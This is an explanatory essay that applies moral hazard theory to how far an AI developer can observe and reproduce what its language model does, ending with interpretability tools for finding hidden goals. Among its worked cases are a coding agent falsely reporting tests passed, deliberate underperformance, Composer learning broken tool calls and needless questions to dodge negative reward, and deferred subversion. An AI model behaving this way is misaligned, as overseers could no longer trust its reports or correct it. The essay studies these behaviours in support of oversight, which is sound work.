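# Can an AI developer see what its system does? Observability of model internals and the hidden-action assumption

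## What moral hazard theory assumes the principal cannot see

In economics, moral hazard arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and cannot see what the agent does. The principal sees only the outcome, such as a harvest, a year's profit, or whether a house has burned down. Luck also affects the outcome, so the principal cannot be sure from the outcome alone whether the agent was diligent. The term comes from insurance, where cover against fire weakens the incentive to be careful and can even create a motive for arson. Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, proposed the plainer name "hidden action" and gave examples outside insurance, including patients who cannot check how diligent their physician is and stockholders who cannot follow managers' decisions in detail.

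Several 2026 papers apply this vocabulary to artificial intelligence. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) treats a language model working on a subtask as the agent, and the person or supervising system that assigned the subtask as the principal. An employer cannot read a worker's brain, but the developer of a language model can read every number inside it, run it again on the same task, and change one detail of the task to see whether the behaviour changes. Whether moral hazard theory still applies to such a principal depends on exactly what the theory assumes the principal cannot see, which is less than people often suppose.

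### The model of 1979

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the standard formal treatment. An agent privately takes an action, a, which can be thought of as effort. The action and a random state of the world determine a monetary outcome, x. The principal sees x but neither a nor the random state. Before the agent acts, the principal announces a schedule, s(x), that sets the agent's pay for each possible outcome. The principal keeps the remainder, x − s(x).

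The agent's utility, which measures how well off the agent is, equals u(s), the benefit of the pay, minus the disutility of effort, which rises as the agent works harder. Their interests conflict only because the principal wants more effort but does not bear this disutility. The agent is also risk averse, meaning that each additional unit of money adds less utility than the last, so the agent prefers a sure wage to a gamble with the same average. In the simplest version, the principal is risk neutral and cares only about averages.

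If the principal could see the action a, it could use a "forcing contract", which pays a fixed wage for the right action and penalizes any other. The agent would do the work and bear no risk, which economists call the first-best solution. When the principal cannot see a, a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work, so pay has to depend on x. Because x depends partly on luck, this exposes the agent to risk, and the principal has to raise the average wage to make the job worth taking. The principal's loss from hidden action is this increase in the average wage, plus any effort it no longer tries to buy.

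How should pay vary with x? Suppose the principal raises the pay promised for one particular outcome by a small amount.

- The expected cost is that amount times f(x,a), the probability of the outcome when the agent takes action a.
- The agent gains u′·f in utility, where u′ is the utility of one more unit of pay. The principal benefits, because a job that is worth more to the agent can pay less elsewhere in the schedule. Call the value of this benefit λ per unit of utility.
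- The agent's reasons for effort change by u′·f_a, where f_a is the change in the probability of x that a little more effort brings about. Call the value of this μ per unit.

At the best schedule the cost and the gains balance at every outcome, f = λu′f + μu′f_a, and dividing through by u′f gives Holmström's condition for a risk-neutral principal:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x,a)/f(x,a)

The left side rises with pay. On the right, only the ratio f_a/f varies with the outcome. This ratio, the derivative of the log-likelihood, is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely, negative for outcomes that effort makes less likely, and large in magnitude when the outcome is strong evidence. The pay schedule therefore works like a statistical test of what the agent did, adding a bonus when the evidence favours effort and a penalty when it is against effort, in proportion to the strength of the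 evidence. Holmström proves that μ is greater than zero under his assumptions, so pay must vary with the outcome and the result is strictly worse than the first best.

The money an outcome brings in should affect the agent's pay only as evidence of whether the agent worked. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) gives an example with three levels of output. Work yields low, middle and high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5; shirking yields them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The best schedule pays least for middle output, even though low output is worse for the principal, because middle output is four times as likely under shirking as under work, while low output is only 1.25 times as likely.

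Holmström (2016) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that this test is odd. The principal designed the pay schedule so that the agent would choose high effort, and knows that the agent has chosen it, so the principal learns nothing about effort from the outcome. The penalties fall on agents who worked but were unlucky. Stole points out that the principal must therefore commit to the schedule in advance. After the agent has acted, both sides would usually gain by replacing the risky pay with a fixed sum, but an agent who foresaw that would not have worked.

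### A wage with numbers

Suppose an agent paid a wage w has utility √w, minus 2 if the agent works. The agent could get a utility of 10 from another job. The task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if not, and success is valuable enough that the employer wants the agent to work.

With effort in plain view, the employer needs √w − 2 = 10, so √w = 12 and the wage is 144.

When effort is hidden, the employer has to set one wage for success and another for failure. Working lowers the agent's utility by 2 and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the gap in √w between success and failure must be 2/0.4 = 5. The job must also still be worth 10 to the agent on average, after subtracting the 2 for effort. Together these conditions give √w = 13 after success and √w = 8 after failure, or wages of 169 and 64. The average wage is 0.8 × 169 + 0.2 × 64 = 148, which is 4 more than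 the employer would pay if it could see effort, even though the agent works exactly as before and is no better off.

Holmström's condition produces the same wages. For this utility function 1/u′ is 2√w, and with only two possible actions the ratio f_a/f becomes one minus the shirker's probability divided by the worker's. The ratio is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for success and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 for failure. With λ = 24 and μ = 4, the right side of the condition is 26 for success and 16 for failure, so √w is 13 and 8. Because failure is stronger evidence about effort than success, the wage is 80 below the full-view level after a failure but only 25 above it after a success.

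Now add an alarm. It sounds 5% of the time when the agent works and 50% of the time when the agent shirks, and, given what the agent did, it is independent of whether the task succeeds. As a detector it is mediocre, since it misses half of all shirking. The employer now has four cases to distinguish, and the same condition gives a wage for each:

| What the employer sees | Probability if the agent works | Probability if the agent shirks | Wage |
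|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no alarm | 0.76 | 0.20 | 147.74 |
| Success, alarm | 0.04 | 0.20 | 124.55 |
| Failure, no alarm | 0.19 | 0.30 | 141.10 |
| Failure, alarm | 0.01 | 0.30 | 34.95 |

The average wage is about 144.42. The alarm cuts the cost of hidden action by roughly nine-tenths, from 4 to 0.42, even though the employer still cannot see what the agent did. Most of the reduction comes from the combination in the last row, which is thirty times as likely when the agent shirks as when the agent works. An agent who fails while the alarm stays silent now gets 141 instead of 64, because the silence is evidence that the agent worked.

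When a schedule based on an alarm like this one succeeds in making the agent work, every alarm that sounds is false. The employer also has to know the alarm's error rates, including how often it would miss shirking, even though the agent no longer shirks. If the agent finds a way to shirk that sets off the alarm only 5% of the time, shirking under the schedule above gives a utility of about 11.8, against 10 for working, so the agent shirks.

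### When a further signal is worth having

A signal is anything the principal observes whose probability depends on what the agent did or is like. Holmström's main result, the informativeness principle, is that adding a signal y to a contract based on the outcome x can make both parties better off if and only if y carries information about the agent's action beyond what x already carries. This condition fails when x is a "sufficient statistic" for the action a, meaning that the joint probability of x and y splits into a part that involves only x and y and a part that involves only x and a: f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)·h(x,a). *Module 3*, Jiang's lecture slides on agency models, gives the example of a y that equals x plus random noise. A principal who already sees x learns nothing more about effort from this y, and basing pay on it would only add risk.

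Holmström shows that even a very noisy signal is worth using with a risk-averse agent, provided the signal is free. The principal can make a very small amount of pay depend on it, and with so little at stake the agent is close to risk neutral, so the improvement in incentives outweighs the added risk. But the principle doesn't establish how much a signal is worth. If the employer instead uses an alarm that sounds 5% of the time for a worker and 6% for a shirker, the average wage falls from 148 to 147.98, so the alarm is worth installing only if it costs very little.

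The principal also does not have to look every time. Holmström considers a rule under which the principal investigates only after a bad outcome. In the wage example, the task fails one time in five when the agent works. An employer who consults the first alarm only after a failure pays 144.46 on average, compared with 144.42 for consulting it every time. Random checks can also be enough. If a check reveals the action exactly and the penalty is unlimited, an arbitrarily small probability of checking keeps the agent to the right action.

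A signal can also be useful if it gives information about luck, even if it gives none directly about the agent. Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort sets the average time until a machine breaks down. In the numerical version, the best contract under hidden effort induces half the effort of the first-best contract, so hidden action reduces effort as well as worsening risk sharing. Holmström then adds a component that the repairman does not control. If the principal can find out which part failed, pay should be higher when it was that component, and any given level of effort becomes cheaper to induce. The same reasoning applies to sharecroppers whose crop has been destroyed by a natural disaster. Holmström's Nobel lecture treats other agents' performance in the same way, since their results under the same conditions help to separate effort from circumstance.

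*Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to Holmström's Nobel prize, limits this strong form of the principle to the model with a single dimension of effort.

### The case in which monitoring gains nothing

All of this depends on the agent being risk averse. In *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that the principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent, even if monitoring reveals the action perfectly. The agent can pay the principal a fixed sum and keep whatever else the project earns. Because the agent then gets the full return on extra effort, it chooses the level of effort the principal would have demanded.

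In an invented example, the agent values every unit of money equally, finds working as bad as losing 20, and could earn 100 elsewhere. Success brings in 400 and failure nothing, with the same probabilities as before, so the proceeds average 320 if the agent works and 160 if it shirks. An employer who could see effort would pay 120 for work and keep 200 on average. An employer who cannot see it charges the agent 200 for the right to the proceeds. Working then leaves the agent with 320 − 200 − 20 = 100 on average, as much as it could earn elsewhere, while shirking leaves 160 − 200 = −40. The agent therefore works, and the employer gets the same 200 without paying for an alarm.

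Besides risk neutrality, the result requires that both parties observe the payoff and agree on the probabilities of good and bad luck. The agent must also have enough money to cover losses, because it bears all the risk and in this example loses 200 after a failure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes this condition explicit. Finally, x must include everything the principal cares about, since owning the project's proceeds gives the agent no reason to avoid damage that never appears in them. A language model seems unlikely to meet these conditions as they stand, because it has no wealth to lose and much of what its developer cares about is not in any measured payoff. The theorem therefore gives an AI developer little reason to stop trying to observe what its system does. It shows that hidden action harms the principal only in combination with something else, which here is an agent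 unwilling or unable to bear the risk.

Harris and Raviv also state the converse, that monitoring can bring gains exactly when the agent is risk averse and the random state is unobserved. A principal who sees both the outcome and the random state can infer the action and has no need to monitor it. When monitoring does help, they show that a pass-or-fail contract is best. The agent receives ordinary pay if the monitor's reading is acceptable and otherwise a fixed, less desirable payment, which can take the form of dismissal. Holmström was not much impressed by the monitors they assumed, which detect any shirking with some positive probability and never depend on the random state. A principal with such a monitor can come as close to the first best as desired, so having one is almost the same as seeing the action. The alarm in the wage example is weaker because it sometimes sounds for honest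 workers too.

### Hidden action, hidden type, and what a court can check

Economists distinguish hidden action from hidden type, which they also call adverse selection. An agent's type is what it is like before the task begins, including its ability, carefulness and goals. For example, a buyer of life insurance who knows they have a high risk of dying young has a hidden type. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) and Rauba and colleagues both separate the two by timing, with hidden information about type before the interaction and hidden action during it. Arrow's second category, hidden information, is wider than hidden type. It includes cases where the agent acts on an observation that the principal lacks, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was appropriate. A patient can watch a surgeon operate, for instance, without knowing whether the operation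 was the right one.

Some writing on AI blurs the distinction between moral hazard and adverse selection. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes moral hazard to a system's internal operations, which the principal cannot fully observe, and the AI counterpart of adverse selection to the "black-box nature" of current models, whose workings people cannot easily interpret. These are nearly the same fact, so one has to specify what the opacity hides. It may hide what the system is doing on a task, which is moral hazard, or what the system was like before it was given the task, which is adverse selection.

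The basic moral hazard model contains no unseen intentions. People who confuse hidden action with hidden type often miss this and describe a system whose intentions nobody can see as a case of moral hazard. Holmström states that principal and agent know each other's utility functions when they sign, and that this shared information makes the problem one of moral hazard. The employer in the wage example knows that the worker dislikes work by exactly 2 and would leave for anything better than 10, but doesn't know whether the worker worked. An employer who was unsure whether the dislike was 2 or 6, or whether the worker secretly wanted the firm to fail, would face a problem of hidden type. For an AI model, type includes a lack of ability and any goal that conflicts with the developer's and that the model already had when the task began, while quietly skipping the tests on a piece of code is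 an action.

In the basic model, a principal who can see and reward the action does not need to look into the agent's motives, because those are known and a forcing contract can secure the action. When the agent's type is unknown, observing one action perfectly may reveal little about the next, because agents with different goals can behave alike when the stakes are low. Rauba and colleagues therefore pair hidden action with better monitoring and feedback on outcomes, and hidden type with screening and with evaluations that can tell superficial from robust alignment. Real cases often involve both problems. Stole notes that the model extends to an agent who has private information before signing and takes a hidden action afterwards, but the weight on incentives, μ, then depends on what the agent reports and may no longer be positive.

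Seeing an action is also different from being able to prove it. A fact is verifiable when a party can establish it before an outsider such as a court or a regulator. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists three obstacles to paying for the action directly. The principal may not observe the action. The principal may observe it, but nobody could have described it fully enough in advance to put it in a contract. Or the contract may describe it and the principal may observe it, but a court still cannot establish what happened. If any one of these obstacles is present, the principal has to base pay on an imprecise measure instead. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* calls a contract incomplete when it fails to specify, in a form a court can enforce, everything about the exchange that affects the parties. A developer can retrain or withdraw its own model without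 a court's agreement, so observation is enough for that purpose, but the developer's observation is not enough for outsiders who have to rely on its word.

### What an AI developer has in hand

The developer of a language model has much more to examine than Holmström's principal, who has x and perhaps one noisy y. Much of this material exists before any task, including the model's weights, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A large model has billions of weights, and the developer has them all in a file. In the terms above, they bear on type, since they are the same at the start of every task. Rauba and colleagues still count them among the things a principal cannot observe because, although the values are easy to read, it is hard to work out which algorithm they carry out.

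The model produces other material as it runs. Activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and the developer can record them at each step. The chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer or action. People can read it without special tools, which makes it the most convenient evidence, but the model produces it, so it is closer to a worker's notes than to a camera recording. Rauba and colleagues observe that the principal in a system of several models usually does not see these traces, and that the traces would become harder to use if more advanced models reasoned in internal numbers instead of words. Logs record what the system did in the outside world, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent. If the logs are complete, the action is in a plain sense not hidden, although someone still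 has to read the logs to see it.

The developer can also copy the model. Loading the same weights again gives another instance of the same model, which the developer can test on the same input, or on that input with one thing changed, as many times as needed. The economics of 1979 has no equivalent. An employer can compare one worker with another, and Holmström's theory explains how to use that comparison, but the employer cannot have the same worker repeat a week with no memory of it and observe the result.

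## Action, policy and intent in a trained system

Like an employer who could replay a worker's week, the developer of a language model still has to decide what to look for, because "what the model did" can mean several things. For example, a coding agent (a language model that can operate a computer) might be asked to fix a bug in a payment program.

The agent's outputs are the easiest part of its work to see. They include ordinary text and tool calls, which are instructions that the model writes and other software carries out, such as to open a file or run a command. Each output comes from a computation, the activations that turned the input into that output. The model also has a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible output for every input. The policy covers the bug the agent was given and every other bug it might have received. People also explain what the agent does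 by attributing beliefs and goals to it, such as the belief that the fault is in the tax calculation or the goal of finishing quickly.

| | Can the developer record it? | Can the developer reproduce it? | Can the developer understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and tool calls | Yes, in logs | Mostly, though their effects in the outside world may not repeat | Usually, given time and expertise |
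| Computation | Yes, or recompute it later from the logged text | Yes, exactly if the developer has prepared for it | Only in small part |
| Policy | The weights fix it, but nobody can write it out | At any input the developer thinks to try | Only by generalizing from the inputs tried |
| Beliefs and goals | No, only evidence for them | No, only the behaviour that suggests them | Only by inference, which may be wrong |

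The developer does not have to store the activations while the model generates text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes how anyone with the weights can feed a finished text back through the model and obtain the activations at every position at once, often at three to five times the speed of generating it. The developer can therefore recover the computation from a log of the text, apart from small rounding differences.

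The policy is too large to treat this way. Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible 20-token continuations. The weights determine the probability of each one, but the developer learns only about those it checks. No file lists the model's beliefs and goals either. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to the incentives that work on people.

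An AI developer can see the system's actions well but knows little about its goals or most of its policy. The principal in Holmström's model is in nearly the opposite position, since it knows the agent's goals and can work out the policy from them, but cannot observe the action.

### The argument from frozen weights

A human worker decides during the week how hard to work. A trained model seems to have nothing left to decide in this sense, which suggests an argument that hidden action disappears for an AI developer:

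1. The weights stay fixed once the developer deploys the model.
2. The weights, the context and the random seed determine the output.
3. The developer has the weights, the context and the seed.

The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, including its instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. The seed is the number that starts the random draws. If the premises are true, the developer can reproduce anything the model does after it receives a task. Training had already fixed how the model would respond to every context, so whatever the developer still does not know is a fact about the model before it received the task, which makes the problem one of hidden type rather than hidden action.

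A seed can determine a language model's output, even though models often give different answers to the same question. Hydari and Iqbal explain how this works. The model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, divide the line from 0 to 1 into four stretches. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.45, which falls in the stretch from 0.3 to 0.6, it picks the third token. But the draws come from a deterministic program, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Two copies of the model with the same context and seed therefore pick the same token, add it to the context, and pick the same token again at the next step.

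In economic terms, the seed is a random factor that the principal can record. Harris and Raviv showed that a principal who sees both the outcome and the random factor can infer the action. Here, the developer can also run the action again.

One could describe a human worker in the same way, as someone whose dispositions on Monday morning already determine what they will do all week. This would not help the employer, because the employer cannot copy the worker. The same kind of description helps an AI developer only to the extent that the three premises hold.

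### Retraining and memory

A model's weights can change after deployment. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and deploys it. The process takes about five hours, so someone who used Composer for a month could encounter more than a hundred sets of weights.

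If Cursor keeps a copy of each version, the argument still applies to each version separately. But it no longer follows that the type was settled before the user delegated anything. One version's actions affect how users respond, and those responses shape the next version, so an action can change the agent's type within hours.

Agents can also change without training. Many keep notes or retrieve records from earlier sessions, and Hydari and Iqbal count this memory as part of the state from which the system assembles each context. A developer who saves the memory at every step can still reproduce what happened. But tests before deployment are less informative, because they usually start with an empty or artificial memory, and the same weights may respond differently with six months of notes in memory. For such an agent, "type" has to mean the weights together with the memory.

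### Why the same input can give different outputs

In most running systems, the same weights, context and seed can produce different outputs, even though mathematically they determine the output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was set to 0, so the software always took the most probable token and made no random draws. The test produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

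The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from a different beginning.

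Developers can remove this variation. When He and colleagues fixed the order of additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement. The slowdown has since shrunk. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a standard system altered its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their system gives identical results whatever the load and takes 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard one. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach for training and deployment, with what the company calls minimal overhead.

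Another solution is to keep better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained identical results on unmodified software by holding fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size varies while the system is running, so the developer has to log one extra whole number for each step the model computes. Recording the settings did not make some routines for compressed models repeatable, because their order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

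Even without exact repetition, the developer can usually establish what happened, because the log contains what the model wrote. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a second party recomputed each token from the logged text with the same seed. A rate of 98% would still leave about 20 mismatches in a 1,000-token answer, so a fresh run could easily diverge. Rounding is therefore more of a problem for a developer who wants to know whether the model would do the same thing again.

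The outside world is harder to repeat because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a seed cannot keep a webpage or a database row from changing. They recommend logging the whole task, including the context, each tool call and its result, any retries and the decisions of automatic safeguards. A developer can then replay the task by supplying the recorded results instead of contacting the real systems. This works as long as the model makes the same calls. If a customer-service agent looked up an order in the original run but, after a small change to its instructions, refers the case to a human, the recording contains no reply from that human. The developer can simulate one, but is then studying the model's behavior in a simulation.

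### Who has the weights, the context and the seed

Most people who delegate work to a language model did not develop it. Gabison and Xian describe a market in which model providers supply companies that build agents, and those companies supply the users. Each has only part of what the argument requires. The model provider has the weights and can record the context that reaches the model, but may not know what a tool call did on another company's computer. The agent's builder knows its tools and memory but often has no access to the weights. The user may see only a finished report. An AI system that supervises others may also lack access to what they did.

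An outside principal may not even know which model did the work. A provider can replace a model with a new version under the same name, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such silent updates among the reasons outputs change. OpenAI gives customers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help them track these changes. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies offering the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

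A customer who has a trusted copy of the model and knows the seed can check whether the provider is running that model. The method of Karvonen and colleagues needed 300 tokens to detect, almost without error, that a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version. A customer of a closed model has no such copy and is in a position close to that of Holmström's principal.

### What reproduction leaves unknown

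All three premises can hold for a developer that runs its own model, keeps complete logs and controls the environment. When they do, the developer can reproduce every output and activation but may still not understand them.

Cankaya built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact result of every step in a small language model, including the rounding errors of several kinds of specialized chip. He checked it on a full pass through all 36 layers of the model. The program fully accounts for how each number was computed, but it doesn't explain why the model favors one answer over another. Similarly, a developer could reproduce a false statement repeatedly without learning whether the model had the correct information.

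Rauba and colleagues argue that even a principal who could observe an AI agent's internal states could not reliably infer its intent. They are replying to the objection that better technology will remove the information gap between principals and AI agents. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that observation reveals type, but a weaker reason to think that hidden action remains, because whether action is hidden depends on evidence about what the agent did, which the logs often supply directly.

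An AI developer may not foresee that an action is possible, for instance that a coding agent could make a failing test pass by editing the test. Replaying the run shows the developer this action afterwards, but the developer could not have penalized it in advance or known to look for it in testing. Standard economic models nearly always exclude this problem by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent and is uncertain only about which one it took.

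The argument's conclusion is right about outputs and tool calls, for a developer in this favourable position. It is less convincing about effort. Whether a model used its full ability on a problem depends on the computation, which the developer has in full but mostly cannot interpret. Calling this "type" because the weights were fixed beforehand does not make it easier to find out, but it does affect how far a finding generalises. An employer who discovers that one worker shirks learns little about the others, whereas a discovery about one copy of a model applies to every copy with the same weights, at least in the same circumstances. Screening by repeated tests is therefore more useful for models than for people.

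### Agency rents and scheming

Around 2020, discussion of AI as a principal-agent problem was largely about how much an AI agent could gain from imperfect monitoring. Economists call this gain an agency rent, meaning whatever the agent gets beyond the minimum it would accept to do the job. Hidden effort does not create a rent by itself. In the wage example, it cost the employer 4 but left the worker no better off.

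An agent with no money to lose does earn a rent. Suppose it also has no other job, values every unit of money equally and finds working as bad as losing 20. As before, it succeeds with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it shirks. The employer has to offer a bonus of 50 for success, because working raises the chance of getting it by 0.4, and 0.4 × 50 = 20. The average bonus is 0.8 × 50 = 40. An employer who could see effort would pay only 20, so the agent's rent is 20.

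On this view, rents matter because AI systems can use them to accumulate resources and influence. Rents would grow if more capable agents and more complex tasks made monitoring harder, and shrink if cheap copying led to more competition between agents. In the argument from frozen weights, copying is instead a way to find out what the original did. That argument also gives some reason to doubt that copies would compete, since identical copies share any disposition to shirk.

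Rauba and colleagues focus more on classifying the agent's conduct than on measuring its gain. They apply the economic categories to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. If the system is already secretly acting against the principal, which other researchers call "covert subversion", they classify this as moral hazard. They classify it as adverse selection if the system behaves well for now to win trust or autonomy that it will exploit later, because it is misleading the principal about its type. Others call this "deferred subversion". Rauba and colleagues suggest treating deployment outside the laboratory as the start of the contract, but concede that the distinction is less clear than in ordinary economics because there is no signed contract with a language model.

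The classification suits an outside customer, who chooses a model without knowing its goals and then cannot see what it does. It is a poor fit for a developer whose model has frozen weights. A model that sabotages a task today is following a policy it already had at deployment, so its sabotage reflects its type as much as the good behaviour of a model waiting to do harm does. The waiting model will eventually do that harm in secret after deployment, which counts as moral hazard under the same timing test, so a single plan changes category over time. The starting point is also arbitrary, because developers give models real work inside the company before releasing them.

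A further difficulty with the comparison to adverse selection is that a model may lack private knowledge of its type, whereas the used-car seller in Rauba and colleagues' example knows the quality of the car. Economic remedies for adverse selection often depend on such knowledge, as when an insurer offers several contracts and lets customers reveal their risk by choosing among them. A model might have a policy of acting harmfully in some rare situation even if nothing in its computation represents this during a test. Its type is then hidden from the developer, but the model has no private knowledge that a choice between options could reveal.

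### Three cases

Suppose the coding agent reports that its fix passed all the tests, but it never ran them. The log contains no command to run the tests, so the omission is not hidden from a developer who checks it, and the developer does not need to look at activations. A customer who receives only the report faces ordinary moral hazard. The developer can tell that the tests never ran without knowing whether the agent meant to deceive or wrote a sentence that usually follows a bug fix. Intent matters for deciding what to change, because requiring other software to run the tests would prevent this shortcut in either case, but an agent that meant to deceive may find another.

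A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to catch, even though the log again contains everything it wrote. Its wrong answer may be identical to one from a model that could not have answered correctly. The two models differ in their computation and in their policy, since the capable one would do better in some other context. Jackson and colleagues describe a real case that is at least close to this. When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

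The reward rule is enough to explain the broken calls, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate, because training would favour such calls whether or not anything in the model resembled an intention. Each broken call or unnecessary question was visible and could have been innocent. The problem with the questions was revealed by a fall in the rate of edits over many interactions, which is evidence about the policy. Cursor then corrected the rewards in both cases, much as Holmström's principal would correct a pay schedule.

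Finally, suppose an agent deletes a customer's records because it wrongly concludes that the law requires this, then truthfully reports what it did and why. It has hidden nothing it did, and its behavior does not meet Rauba and colleagues' definition of scheming, which requires deliberate withholding or distortion. A lie detector would find no lie, since the agent believes what it writes. The developer does not know the agent's type, in this case a mistaken belief or a poor sense of when to ask first, and the agent could not have disclosed this because it was unaware of any mistake. A developer who does not know the law either could watch the deletion and see nothing wrong, like the patient in Arrow's example who watches the surgeon operate.

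## Reading weights and activations to find hidden goals

A developer who watches an agent delete a customer's records cannot tell from that which mistaken belief led to the deletion. But if the model has such a belief, or a goal that conflicts with the developer's, something in its weights must account for it. Since the developer has all the weights, they might be able to find the belief or goal by inspecting them before giving the agent any work.

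A language model's weights are hard to interpret because they are only numbers in a very long calculation. To process a word, the model multiplies a list of numbers by some of its weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through dozens of layers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights towards better outputs, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. Llama 3.3 70B, which several of the experiments below use, has about 70 billion weights. Recording activations narrows the search to what the model computes on one input, but activations are hard to read too. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) studies much smaller models, but even in these the activation at one word and one layer is a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, and usually no single number stands for one concept. In theory, under standard assumptions from cryptography, a model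 can also have hidden behaviours that no feasible inspection of its weights would reveal.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many tools for reading activations assume that a model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many of the numbers, and adds several of these patterns together. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model represents "recipe" as (1, 0), "French" as (0, 1) and "sarcasm" as (0.7, 0.7). An activation of (0.7, 0.7) could then mean sarcasm at full strength, or recipe and French each at strength 0.7. A sparse autoencoder resolves the ambiguity by using the fewest concepts, which here means sarcasm alone.

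A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of recorded activations. Its encoder converts an activation into a long list of strengths, one for each "feature", and nearly all of these strengths must be zero. Its decoder has a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Training reduces the difference between this sum and the original activation. Researchers don't specify which concepts the features should represent, so the features are whatever directions allow the network to rebuild many activations from a few features at a time. Wu and Che's version has 65,536 features.

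Features come without labels, so researchers or another language model read the passages where a feature is most active and propose a description of what it represents. This description may be wrong or too broad. Researchers can test it by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. If adding a "sarcasm" feature makes the output more sarcastic, the description is more believable.

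A sparse autoencoder can only report concepts in its dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which auditors tried to identify a goal that researchers had planted in a model by training it on invented documents. The auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on those documents but failed with one trained on other text. A developer can train the autoencoder on everything the model saw, but this may not help find a goal that no document describes.

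### Descriptions in ordinary language

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Such a model, called an activation oracle, receives an activation and a question about it, such as whether the model believes the user is a doctor, and produces an answer. Training requires examples with known answers, which researchers can get by recording a model's activations while it follows a known instruction. However, the wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles on a single narrow set of examples, rewording the questions shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

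The natural-language autoencoder, which the same researchers introduced in May 2026, needs no questions or known answers. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The describer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The rebuilder sees only those paragraphs and has to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt version, training tries to minimize

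average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original list of numbers and the rebuilt one. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers record an activation from the model under study.
2. The describer writes several different descriptions of it.
3. The rebuilder turns each description into an activation, and the researchers measure the error.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, adjusts the describer towards the descriptions that led to smaller errors.
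5. The rebuilder learns to make a smaller error from the same descriptions.

The text is the only channel between the two models, so the describer can improve only by writing things that help to identify the activation. Suppose the model under study has picked up cues that a user is Russian, and this affects the activation. A description that mentions Russian will let the rebuilder reconstruct the activation more accurately than one that doesn't, so training will favour it.

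The researchers score each system by dividing its average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. Guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Their finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lose a fair amount of information.

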